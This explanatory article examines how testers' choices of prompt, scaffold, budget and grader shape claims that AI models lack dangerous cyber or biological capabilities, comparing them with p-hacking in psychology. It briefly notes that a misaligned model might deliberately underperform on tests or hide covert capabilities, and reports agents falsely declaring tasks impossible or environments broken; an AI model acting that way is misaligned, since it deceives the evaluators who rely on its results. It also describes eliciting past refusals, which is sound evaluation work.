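# Analysts' choices in red-teaming and claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

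## What is being claimed when a model is said to lack a dangerous capability?

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test the most advanced AI models for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Often the tests don't reveal such an ability, and the developer may then publish an absence claim, which is a statement that the model lacks a given dangerous capability or has it only below a stated level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, states that none of the three reaches the company's "High" threshold in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains several absence claims. Anthropic treats that model as lacking "CB-2" capabilities, its label for abilities relating to novel chemical and biological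 weapons, and sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on how the testers worded the request, which tools they gave the model, how long they let it work and what they counted as success. Most of these decisions could reasonably have gone another way. Such choices, made in designing, running, scoring or reporting a test, are called analyst degrees of freedom. Two competent teams who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

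### One test, from threat to threshold

A test for a dangerous capability starts from an account of how a model could help to cause harm. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind (2025) based this account on an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in such attacks. It identified seven typical kinds of attack, looked for the stages where AI could most reduce an attacker's costs, and wrote 50 challenges. Testing a model on a real hospital network would be irresponsible, so the challenges are safe stand-in tasks that should require the same skills as a real attack. Biology tests need stand-ins too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, and only in simulation.

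Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges as a stand-in for hacking. They hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to find it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test in detail. The test's budget is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

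| Part | What it is | In the test by Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task | A safe exercise that represents the threat | 40 professional-level challenges from the benchmark Cybench |
| Prompt | The instructions the model receives | Told the model that these were cybersecurity tasks, but not explicitly that this was an evaluation |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act | A loop of messages and actions, with tools for running Bash and Python code on a Linux system |
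| Budget | The limit on tokens, turns, attempts, money or time | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with no limit on actions or clock time |
| Grader | The program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded | Right or wrong according to the flag, with unlimited submissions |
| Score | A summary of the grader's decisions | Drawn from 10 runs of every challenge, 400 attempts in all |

A specification is one complete set of these choices. Halving the token budget or removing the Python tool creates a different specification, which may give a different score.

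The score hides a choice of its own. The plainest score is the share of attempts that succeed. Another is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and for many dangers it is the more relevant number, because an attacker can try ten times and keep the attempt that worked. Testers usually make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

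$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no success. If a model solves a challenge once in ten runs, its pass@1 on that challenge is 0.1, its pass@5 is 0.5 and its pass@10 is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a larger case, 50 successes in 200 samples, where pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. A tester could report either number from the same logs.

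*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the formula above, warns that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, gives a consistent underestimate. For one success in ten runs, this shortcut puts pass@5 at 0.41 instead of 0.5. The error makes a claim that the model lacks a capability look stronger than it is. When there are no successes, both methods return zero for every k, and how strongly those zeros support the claim is a separate statistical question.

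Finally, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds seldom use the same units as scores. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No number of solved capture-the-flag challenges can establish that a model meets this definition, so somebody has to judge, and their judgement can differ from what the score suggests. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that crossed its developer's early-warning line for help with cyberattacks, although the developer judged that it had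 not reached the threshold itself.

### What a model can do and what its safeguards allow

Agents scored lower on the Cybench test than the testers expected. When the testers read the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports the same problem across 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several gave up on hard tasks, and in around 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that they didn't have enough information to solve the task. A pass rate counts all of these as failures to hack.

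A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Capability tests measure what the model can do, while safeguard tests check whether its protections (its training to refuse, and the filters that block certain exchanges) stop a user who wants the dangerous thing. Red-teaming, a term from war games and computer security for playing the attacker, usually means testing safeguards, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation. CSET proposes testing versions of the model with and without safeguards side by side.

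SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why that helps. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received variants of a single model checkpoint with different protections, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. On a benchmark about evading screening, an early variant with the external filters off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. A team that saw only the updated variant and counted refusals as failures would have scored the ability at zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released under two names, with Mythos having looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users.

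So a capability test has to get past the refusals. Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Its purpose, according to one developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". Refusals can be hard to recognise because they can look much like inability. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and missed many refusals. Some models dropped the task and blamed a broken environment or an unsolvable challenge, and the team had to widen its definition of refusal to catch these cases.

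Even a good capability test does not measure actual harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, defines dangerous capability as the potential to move an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition excludes actual harm because that also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the output.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose the testers have dealt with the refusals and the model still fails. "The model lacks the capability" could then mean any of four things:

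1. The model did not do it in these runs.
2. It rarely does it under this specification.
3. No specification within a stated amount of effort makes it do it.
4. Nobody could get it to do it.

Claim 1 records what happened, so it can be false only if there was a grading or logging mistake. Claim 2 is about what would happen in further runs with the same set-up. Claim 3 also covers other prompts, scaffolds and budgets, so testers have to search across them, and the claim means little until they state how large that search was. Claim 4 applies with no limit on effort.

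Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish claim 4, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. They are less absolute about misuse by people, where testers need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This is claim 3 with the effort set above anything an attacker could manage. Testers may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose these if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, leak or are public. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that evaluations at the time of writing missed important threats or under-elicited the models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published a year later, likewise says that the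 tests of its time could not yet "rule out a given harmful capability". Attackers' effort is the wrong standard for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since the model might use abilities that no human tester found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

Developers' published wording seldom makes clear which claim they intend. Read strictly, "We see no indication" is close to claim 1, but a reader deciding whether to worry will probably take it for claim 3. The CB-2 judgement looks like claim 3 without a stated amount of effort. OpenAI declined to make claim 3 when it wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability.

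### Why a failure needs an explanation

One genuine, reproduced success shows that a model can do the task tested, no matter how often it later fails. Testers should check that the success is genuine, because a model sometimes finds the flag somewhere it was left by accident, or finds the answer by searching the web. A failure has many possible causes. Some failures are spurious, meaning that they come from something easily fixed, such as a missing program, a dropped connection or an answer in the wrong format, and not from a lack of ability. Evaluators who certify the security of ordinary products face a related imbalance. *SoK* (2026) points out that a completed connection is evidence in itself, but when a product correctly rejects a connection on an encrypted channel, evaluators see only that the connection ended, not why.

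A dispute about a children's puzzle shows how hard it can be to explain a model's failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to list every move. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks, and the team concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

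Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the longest answers could not fit within the models' token limits. At ten tokens a move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, and the models had at most 64,000. Even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would have scored zero because its answer would have been cut off. Lawsen then asked several models, including one from the original study, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and their accuracy was very high, though over few trials. A worse fault was that the study's River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers with a three-person boat, yet the grader marked the models wrong for failing to find one.

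But the cut-off explains only some of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases above 12 disks and noted that the collapse begins at seven or eight, where a solution takes only about 100 to 200 moves. With ten disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000, which a shortage of space can hardly explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun in which no answer was cut off, and length was not the main obstacle there either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for a few moves at a time, and their model still had trouble at around eight disks. The same model handled River Crossing with 100 pairs once they kept to solvable versions. The original zeros therefore had at least three causes (a length limit,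 an impossible task and a real weakness), and no one could distinguish them from the scores alone.

Claim 1 was never in dispute. Claim 2 holds for larger stacks, because these models rarely succeed when asked to write out every move in one go. Changing the prompt to ask for a program was enough to refute claim 3. Later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a system that broke the 20-disk puzzle into small steps and made more than a million moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues object that allowing programs would reveal nothing about a model's own reasoning. That is a fair answer for their question, but it doesn't make a dangerous capability less worrying, because an attacker can use a working exploit whether the model reasoned its way to it or wrote a script.

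### Who relies on absence claims

Developers use claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability to decide which safeguards it gets. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how firms set the point at which a model's abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI tightened security around a model called Astra because it could not claim that the model lacked such a capability. It also paused internal work that fell short of the new controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. A claim about one model does not carry over to its successor. The previous December, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High level in cybersecurity, but predicted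 that later models soon would. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Governments also act on what developers tell them about capabilities. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of partners. A regulator that reads "below High" in a system card needs to know which of the four claims the developer is making before deciding whether to ask for more.

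The third group writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Barnett and Thiergart note that such arguments often rest on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, the first being that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The first limitation the report lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

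## What did other sciences learn about analysts' choices?

Experimental psychologists faced the problem of analysts' choices well before AI testers did. Around 2010, some of them stopped believing many of the findings in their own journals, though they didn't suspect fraud. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall guessing that researchers were running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the ones that worked, a habit they later named p-hacking. People thought dropping measures, conditions or participants to get a publishable result was "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk", and many researchers, including these three, readily admitted doing it.

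### How honest choices add up

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A researcher who only studied effects that don't exist should therefore get a false positive in about one study out of twenty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how that rate changes when the researcher leaves a few decisions open. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers for each scenario, usually with 20 simulated people per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

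| Decision left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, look for a difference between the genders, or do neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The two measures and the extra people | 14.4% |
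| Both of these and the gender options | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, the four decisions make a researcher more likely than not to find an effect in random numbers, though none of them looks alarming by itself. Even with a significance threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate is 21.5%.

The same team also produced a false result with real people. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. By date of birth, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. Every statement in that report was true. In the full version, the team disclosed that they had tested 34 students, used a third song, asked a dozen questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and the difference was not significant without this adjustment.

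Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity combined with researchers' wish for a result. In about 30 articles they reviewed, researchers discarded reaction times as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely come to believe that the one that gave the publishable answer was the right one.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If a researcher makes choices such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare before seeing the data, the p-value is valid. If a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, it isn't. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither. They look at the data, pick the analysis that now seems sensible, and run only that one. But a p-value describes what would happen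 across all the data sets that chance might have produced. With a different data set the same researcher would have run a different test, so the 5% false-positive rate no longer holds.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. A pattern that appeared only in pink would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy had one hypothesis and did not fish for results. They object that one hypothesis corresponds to many statistical tests, and that the data can influence which test researchers run without anyone noticing that a choice was made.

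As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed in 2011 that researchers report every measure, condition and exclusion, and their rule for when to stop collecting data. They also recommended at least 20 people per group, which they now consider the least important item. They later checked how new studies in three leading journals cited them. They found 23 articles that referred to the recommendations, most often only to the minimum of 20, and four that cited the full set. People might treat standards for AI evaluations the same way, mostly citing whichever item is easiest to meet.

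### The same data in many hands

Analysts' choices can change a result even when the analysts have little reason to want a particular answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams knew that their work would be made public whatever they found. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. This range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the estimate of 2.93 had a confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66 and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, a journal that received just one of these analyses, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of getting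 one that found no significant effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. More expert teams disagreed about as much as less expert ones, and neither the team leaders' initial beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of the methods explained the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration, which means recording the methods before collecting the data, would not have removed the spread, because each team would have registered a different plan. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Auer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 73 teams on a question about immigration, and their estimates also varied widely.

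Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the football project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and attribute the teams' differing results mainly to an unclear research question, which left the teams partly answering different questions. That may defend social science against the charge that it cannot give definite answers, but capability testing has the same problem, because "the model lacks the capability" can mean at least four different things.

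Another objection is that organisers of such projects tend to choose data that invite disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and giving one claim from each to at least five analysts. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst reached the original conclusion. Effect sizes were less stable, and only 34% of the reanalyses that allowed a comparison came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. Agreement may be lower in the literature as a whole, because the project had already removed studies whose published numbers could not be reproduced and the reanalysts could read the original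 paper. But some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, which would have lowered agreement in the project.

Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which is mildly encouraging because capability tests are closer to experiments. But all these projects gave the analysts finished data. An AI tester who picks the prompt, the scaffold and the budget also decides what data will exist, so two teams have more room to diverge.

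Researchers can now repeat such projects cheaply with language models. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with agents built on four models. Each agent received one of three data sets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other decisions itself. On a question about television news and political views, runs that passed a check for sound method gave both positive and negative estimates. The team also varied the agents' instructions, or "persona", from saying that the hypothesis was implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Between these two extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set.

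Those figures compare a sceptic with an analyst told to find support. Telling the agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, which fits the weak influence of prior beliefs in the football study. If this carries over to safety teams, a tester's private optimism is less of a worry than a manager who keeps asking for a particular answer. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of those with the strongest encouragement to p-hack, against 23% of the neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Documenting methods in detail also seems to help. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's own.

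### When the convenient answer is "nothing found"

Psychologists usually wanted an effect, and when there wasn't one, they had to search the noise for something that looked like one. A developer preparing to release a model often benefits more from a null result, meaning that the model did not do the dangerous thing or that the test detected no difference. A missing program, a clumsy prompt, a short budget or an unnoticed refusal will each lower the model's score, while few ordinary mistakes raise it. A team can therefore wrongly conclude that a capability is absent without any searching, by running one weak test and stopping there.

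Simmons and colleagues now call their minimum of 20 people per group "comically low", because it is too few to detect that men are heavier than women. Such a small sample was a handicap for psychologists hoping to find an effect, and p-hacking was a way around it. But someone hoping to show that men and women weigh the same would have an incentive to keep the sample small.

Forking paths also include the choice of which results to investigate. In the Cybench test, a surprisingly low score led the testers to read the transcripts. That choice depended on the data, and it was a good one. But if the testers had expected a weak model, the same score would have looked right, and they might not have read them. Testers are also likely to check a surprisingly high score for leaked answers. If they investigate only the results that surprise them, their expectations will shape what they report.

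Searching through specifications also has a different effect in capability testing. In psychology, trying many analyses and reporting the best one creates false positives, because noise will eventually cross the significance threshold. In capability testing, this search is a large part of the job, because a working exploit is not noise. If a model has a dangerous ability and each of four different set-ups has an independent 20% chance of revealing it, a team that tries one set-up will miss the ability 80% of the time, while a team that tries all four will miss it 41% of the time. The equivalent of p-hacking here would be to try all four and report the lowest score, or to deliberately try only one.

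Medical researchers have long run studies in which they hope to find "no difference". A non-inferiority trial, for example, aims to show that a new treatment is not materially worse than an existing one. If patients skip their pills or doctors record outcomes carelessly, the two groups look more alike, and the new treatment is more likely to pass. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration as saying that when a well-run trial designed to find a difference finds one, "the result speaks for itself". A non-inferiority trial depends on something it doesn't measure, which is whether the existing drug had its expected effect this time. If it did, the trial has "assay sensitivity", meaning it could have shown a difference from a placebo.

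A capability test needs something similar, such as evidence that a person or another model with the ability would have succeeded using the same tools, budget and grader. Without that evidence, a score of zero may only mean that the test was broken. Fleming (2011) advises using other designs wherever possible because of the uncertainties inherent in non-inferiority trials. AI testers seldom have that option, because a claim that a capability is absent always rests on finding nothing. Even a demanding design can be gamed. *Incentives and Noninferiority Designs*, an article in the newsletter Sensible Medicine, complains that academic researchers increasingly game the outcome they measure and the margin that counts as "not worse". In a capability test, the corresponding choices are the stand-in task and the threshold.

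### Incentives to find danger

Some people who test a model would rather find a dangerous capability than not. Silberzahn and colleagues note that authors have strong incentives to find positive results, while critics who reanalyse the data need a different result to get published. Outside evaluators may be in the critics' position. A report that a new model can break into a bank will probably attract more attention than another report that it can't, and attention can bring funding and influence. Developers have mixed motives, since an impressive hacking score also advertises the model.

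Scores can also be too high without any such motive if testers tune the elicitation on the same tasks they use for the final score. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and a team tries 20 equally good scaffolds, each with a 30% chance of solving any given task. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically solve about 17 tasks, or 43%. If the threshold were 40%, the team would announce that the model had crossed it. Scoring the chosen scaffold on held-out tasks, which the team did not use for tuning, would bring the score back to around 30%.

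This inflation affects claims about how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't cast doubt on any single exploit that the testers have checked. It can even strengthen a claim that the model lacks a capability. If the best of 20 honestly tuned scaffolds still scores well below the threshold on the tasks used for tuning, the model fell short despite 20 chances at a lucky high score.

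## How much can the prompt and the scaffold change the conclusion?

In April 2024, researchers at Meta tested whether language models could exploit software flaws. They used a fixed prompt and no scaffold, and concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Later that year, two researchers at Google gave some of the same models tools and room to reason, and the top score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

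### One prompt and no tools

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) generated small vulnerable programs at random to stop models from answering from memory. In the buffer overflow tests, a program copies the user's input into a small part of memory, and an input that is too long overwrites a neighbouring value. A model scored 0.5 for changing that value and 1.0 for changing it to a number in the required range. The paper also generated a working solution for every program, so unlike the River Crossing test, this test contained no impossible tasks.

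Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Models that were better at coding in general did better, and Bhatt and colleagues thought that the ability to exploit flaws might grow with coding ability.

Each prompt contained a program's whole source code and asked for a reply in JSON, a machine-readable format, with a single field for the answer. This made grading easy, but the model couldn't write out any reasoning first. The team tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support JSON output.

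Low scores support a claim about this one set-up, but the team's conclusion was about real attacks, in which attackers can try other set-ups.

### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown security flaws. They built a scaffold called Project Naptime, which imitates how a human researcher works. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts, and run the program in a debugger to see what an input did. It had up to 16 steps per attempt, and the system automatically checked whether its solution worked. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt with 1, 10 and 20 attempts per challenge, which lets readers separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the scaffold.

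| Model (buffer overflow tests) | Meta's paper | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

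With the original prompt, allowing 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, but much of the gain was luck. Every success earned only half marks, which required an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. The GPT models hit that range more often than the Gemini models because their answers varied more. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 means it half-solved about 40% of the challenges and fully solved none. A tester who only added attempts would not have discovered that the model could solve them all.

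The scaffold made the larger difference, raising GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.71 with a single attempt. Within one attempt, the model can try an input, see what happens and correct it. Glazunov and Brand did not test the debugger, the feedback and the room for reasoning separately, so we can't tell from their scores which mattered most. With ten attempts, the score reached 1.00. The twentyfold improvement they report, from 0.05 to 1.00, therefore combines the effects of the scaffold and the repeated attempts.

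The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt didn't say that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, and at first neither did the Naptime prompt. Glazunov and Brand saw from the logs that this omission was holding the smaller models back. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Without that sentence, the test partly measured whether a model could guess the testers' goal, which a real attacker would state in the prompt.

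Weaker models gained little from the scaffold itself. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, although Glazunov and Brand expected that the extra sentence would have helped it too. Naptime requires a model to make several tool calls in a row without a mistake, and smaller models often couldn't. Testers who use one elaborate scaffold for every model may therefore underestimate the weaker ones.

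Scores also rose less on a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a more complicated program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but the scaffold caused only part of the increase. Glazunov and Brand had switched to a more reliable crash detector, which alone doubled the model's single-attempt score to 0.32. Some programs also had an unintended, much easier way to crash. Once they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, both using the new detector. The scaffold therefore added 0.23, much less than the 0.60 that the first comparison suggests. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the scaffold than without it.

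The retest refuted any claim that these models could not solve the buffer overflow challenges, but it left open Meta's forecast about real attacks. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work. A benchmark challenge always contains a flaw and a known way to reach it, whereas much of the real work is finding out where to look. So both teams doubted that the models of 2024 would have much practical effect. But the low scores Meta reported were poor evidence for that view, because GPT-4 Turbo could solve every buffer overflow challenge when it had better tools.

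### Exploit benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, evaluators were testing models on flaws from widely used software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 bugs, all since fixed, in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Models earn credit for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution (running any code the attacker chooses). Each model had three runs per bug, with 300 turns per run, and its best results counted.

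Every model ran in a bare set-up and in a "nudged" one. The nudges reminded the model to submit its work for grading, warned it when it was running low on turns, and asked it to continue if it stopped early. GPT-5.5 also ran in a third set-up, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The middle tier in this table means controlled access to memory inside V8's security sandbox.

| Bugs out of 41 | Bare | Nudged | Developer's own tool |
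|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, middle tier | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, full code execution | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, middle tier | 16 | 8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7, middle tier | 12 | 12 | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview, full code execution | 18 | 16 | not tested |

If Lee and Brumley had stopped after the first two set-ups, they could have reported that GPT-5.5 never achieved full code execution. In Codex, it did so once, at about a fifth of the cost per run. In a summary in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) count two bugs that a model other than Mythos Preview fully exploited, both with a proprietary scaffold.

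Nudging seems to have hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro badly, but some of the lost points are due to failures in the connection to the provider, which ended runs early and were about three times as common in the nudged runs. For Mythos Preview, the difference between 18 bugs fully exploited when bare and 16 when nudged could easily be chance, since it typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the bugs it fully exploited. It did not exploit all the same bugs in the two set-ups, though. Cheng and colleagues give a combined total of 21, so it must have fully exploited 13 bugs in both set-ups, five only when bare and three only when nudged.

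Lee and Brumley think that scaffolds matter much less than models. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 bugs without any help, while GPT-5.5 fully exploited only one with the best scaffold they tried. They also doubt that more turns would have helped the weaker models, because many runs stalled before using all their turns.

Those unused turns are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that gives up early leaves turns unused whether or not it could have gone further. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same benchmark with up to 2,000 turns. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, for example to say that further progress is impossible. More than 90% of runs ended this way before the turns ran out.

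To find out, Kang and colleagues told the models to continue, and had them summarise their work whenever their history grew too long. On the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, this raised the share of abilities that MiMo-V2.6-Pro demonstrated from 32.4% to 53.3%. Kang and colleagues then noticed that the models' summaries often declared some step impossible, and that a model tended to stop sooner after reading such a summary. In effect, the models were claiming that they lacked an ability, and some of these claims were wrong, because the model later completed the "impossible" step in the same run.

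When a model keeps stopping, the improved scaffold starts a fresh summary and has the model write that it has not yet found a way, instead of that no way exists. MiMo's share rose to 67.0%. Neither model had achieved full code execution on any of the 21 bugs under the original rule, but with the improved scaffold MiMo did so on five and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two. More elaborate scaffolds did not always help, and some alternatives did worse than plain summaries.

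MiMo's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5 from Lee and Brumley's data, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. The result shows that a model can stop long before it reaches its limit, but not that GPT-5.5 would have improved as much with the new scaffold.

Early stopping probably also affected the results in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), which tested models on 898 real vulnerabilities, running each model in its recommended scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, against 67 for Opus 4.6, and often quit after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that the newer model was less dangerous, but it may have scored lower only because it stopped sooner.

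Wang and colleagues also disclose that Mythos Preview, which came first with 157 successes, had an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues state in their summary of the same benchmark that all models ran with identical prompts. The extra file may have made little difference, but someone who read only the summary would not know about it.

#### Changing only the scaffold

Comparisons of one model in several scaffolds produce some of the largest differences. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 tasks related to finding vulnerabilities, in which they had to find an input that would make a program take a specified path through its code. Qwen3.7-Max solved none of the tasks in a general-purpose scaffold called Terminus 2, 1.7% in Codex, 13.3% in Qwen Coder, which is made by the model's developer, and 30.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GLM-5.2 solved 10.0% in Terminus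 2 and 41.7% in Claude Code. Models had only one attempt at each task, but the difference between 0 and 18 tasks solved by Qwen3.7-Max is too large to be due to chance.

Kimi-K2.6 typically made more than three times as many tool calls in Terminus 2 as in its developer's tool but solved fewer tasks, so low scores did not simply reflect a lack of activity. Shi and colleagues warn against generalising from their comparisons with developers' own tools, which cover only two models.

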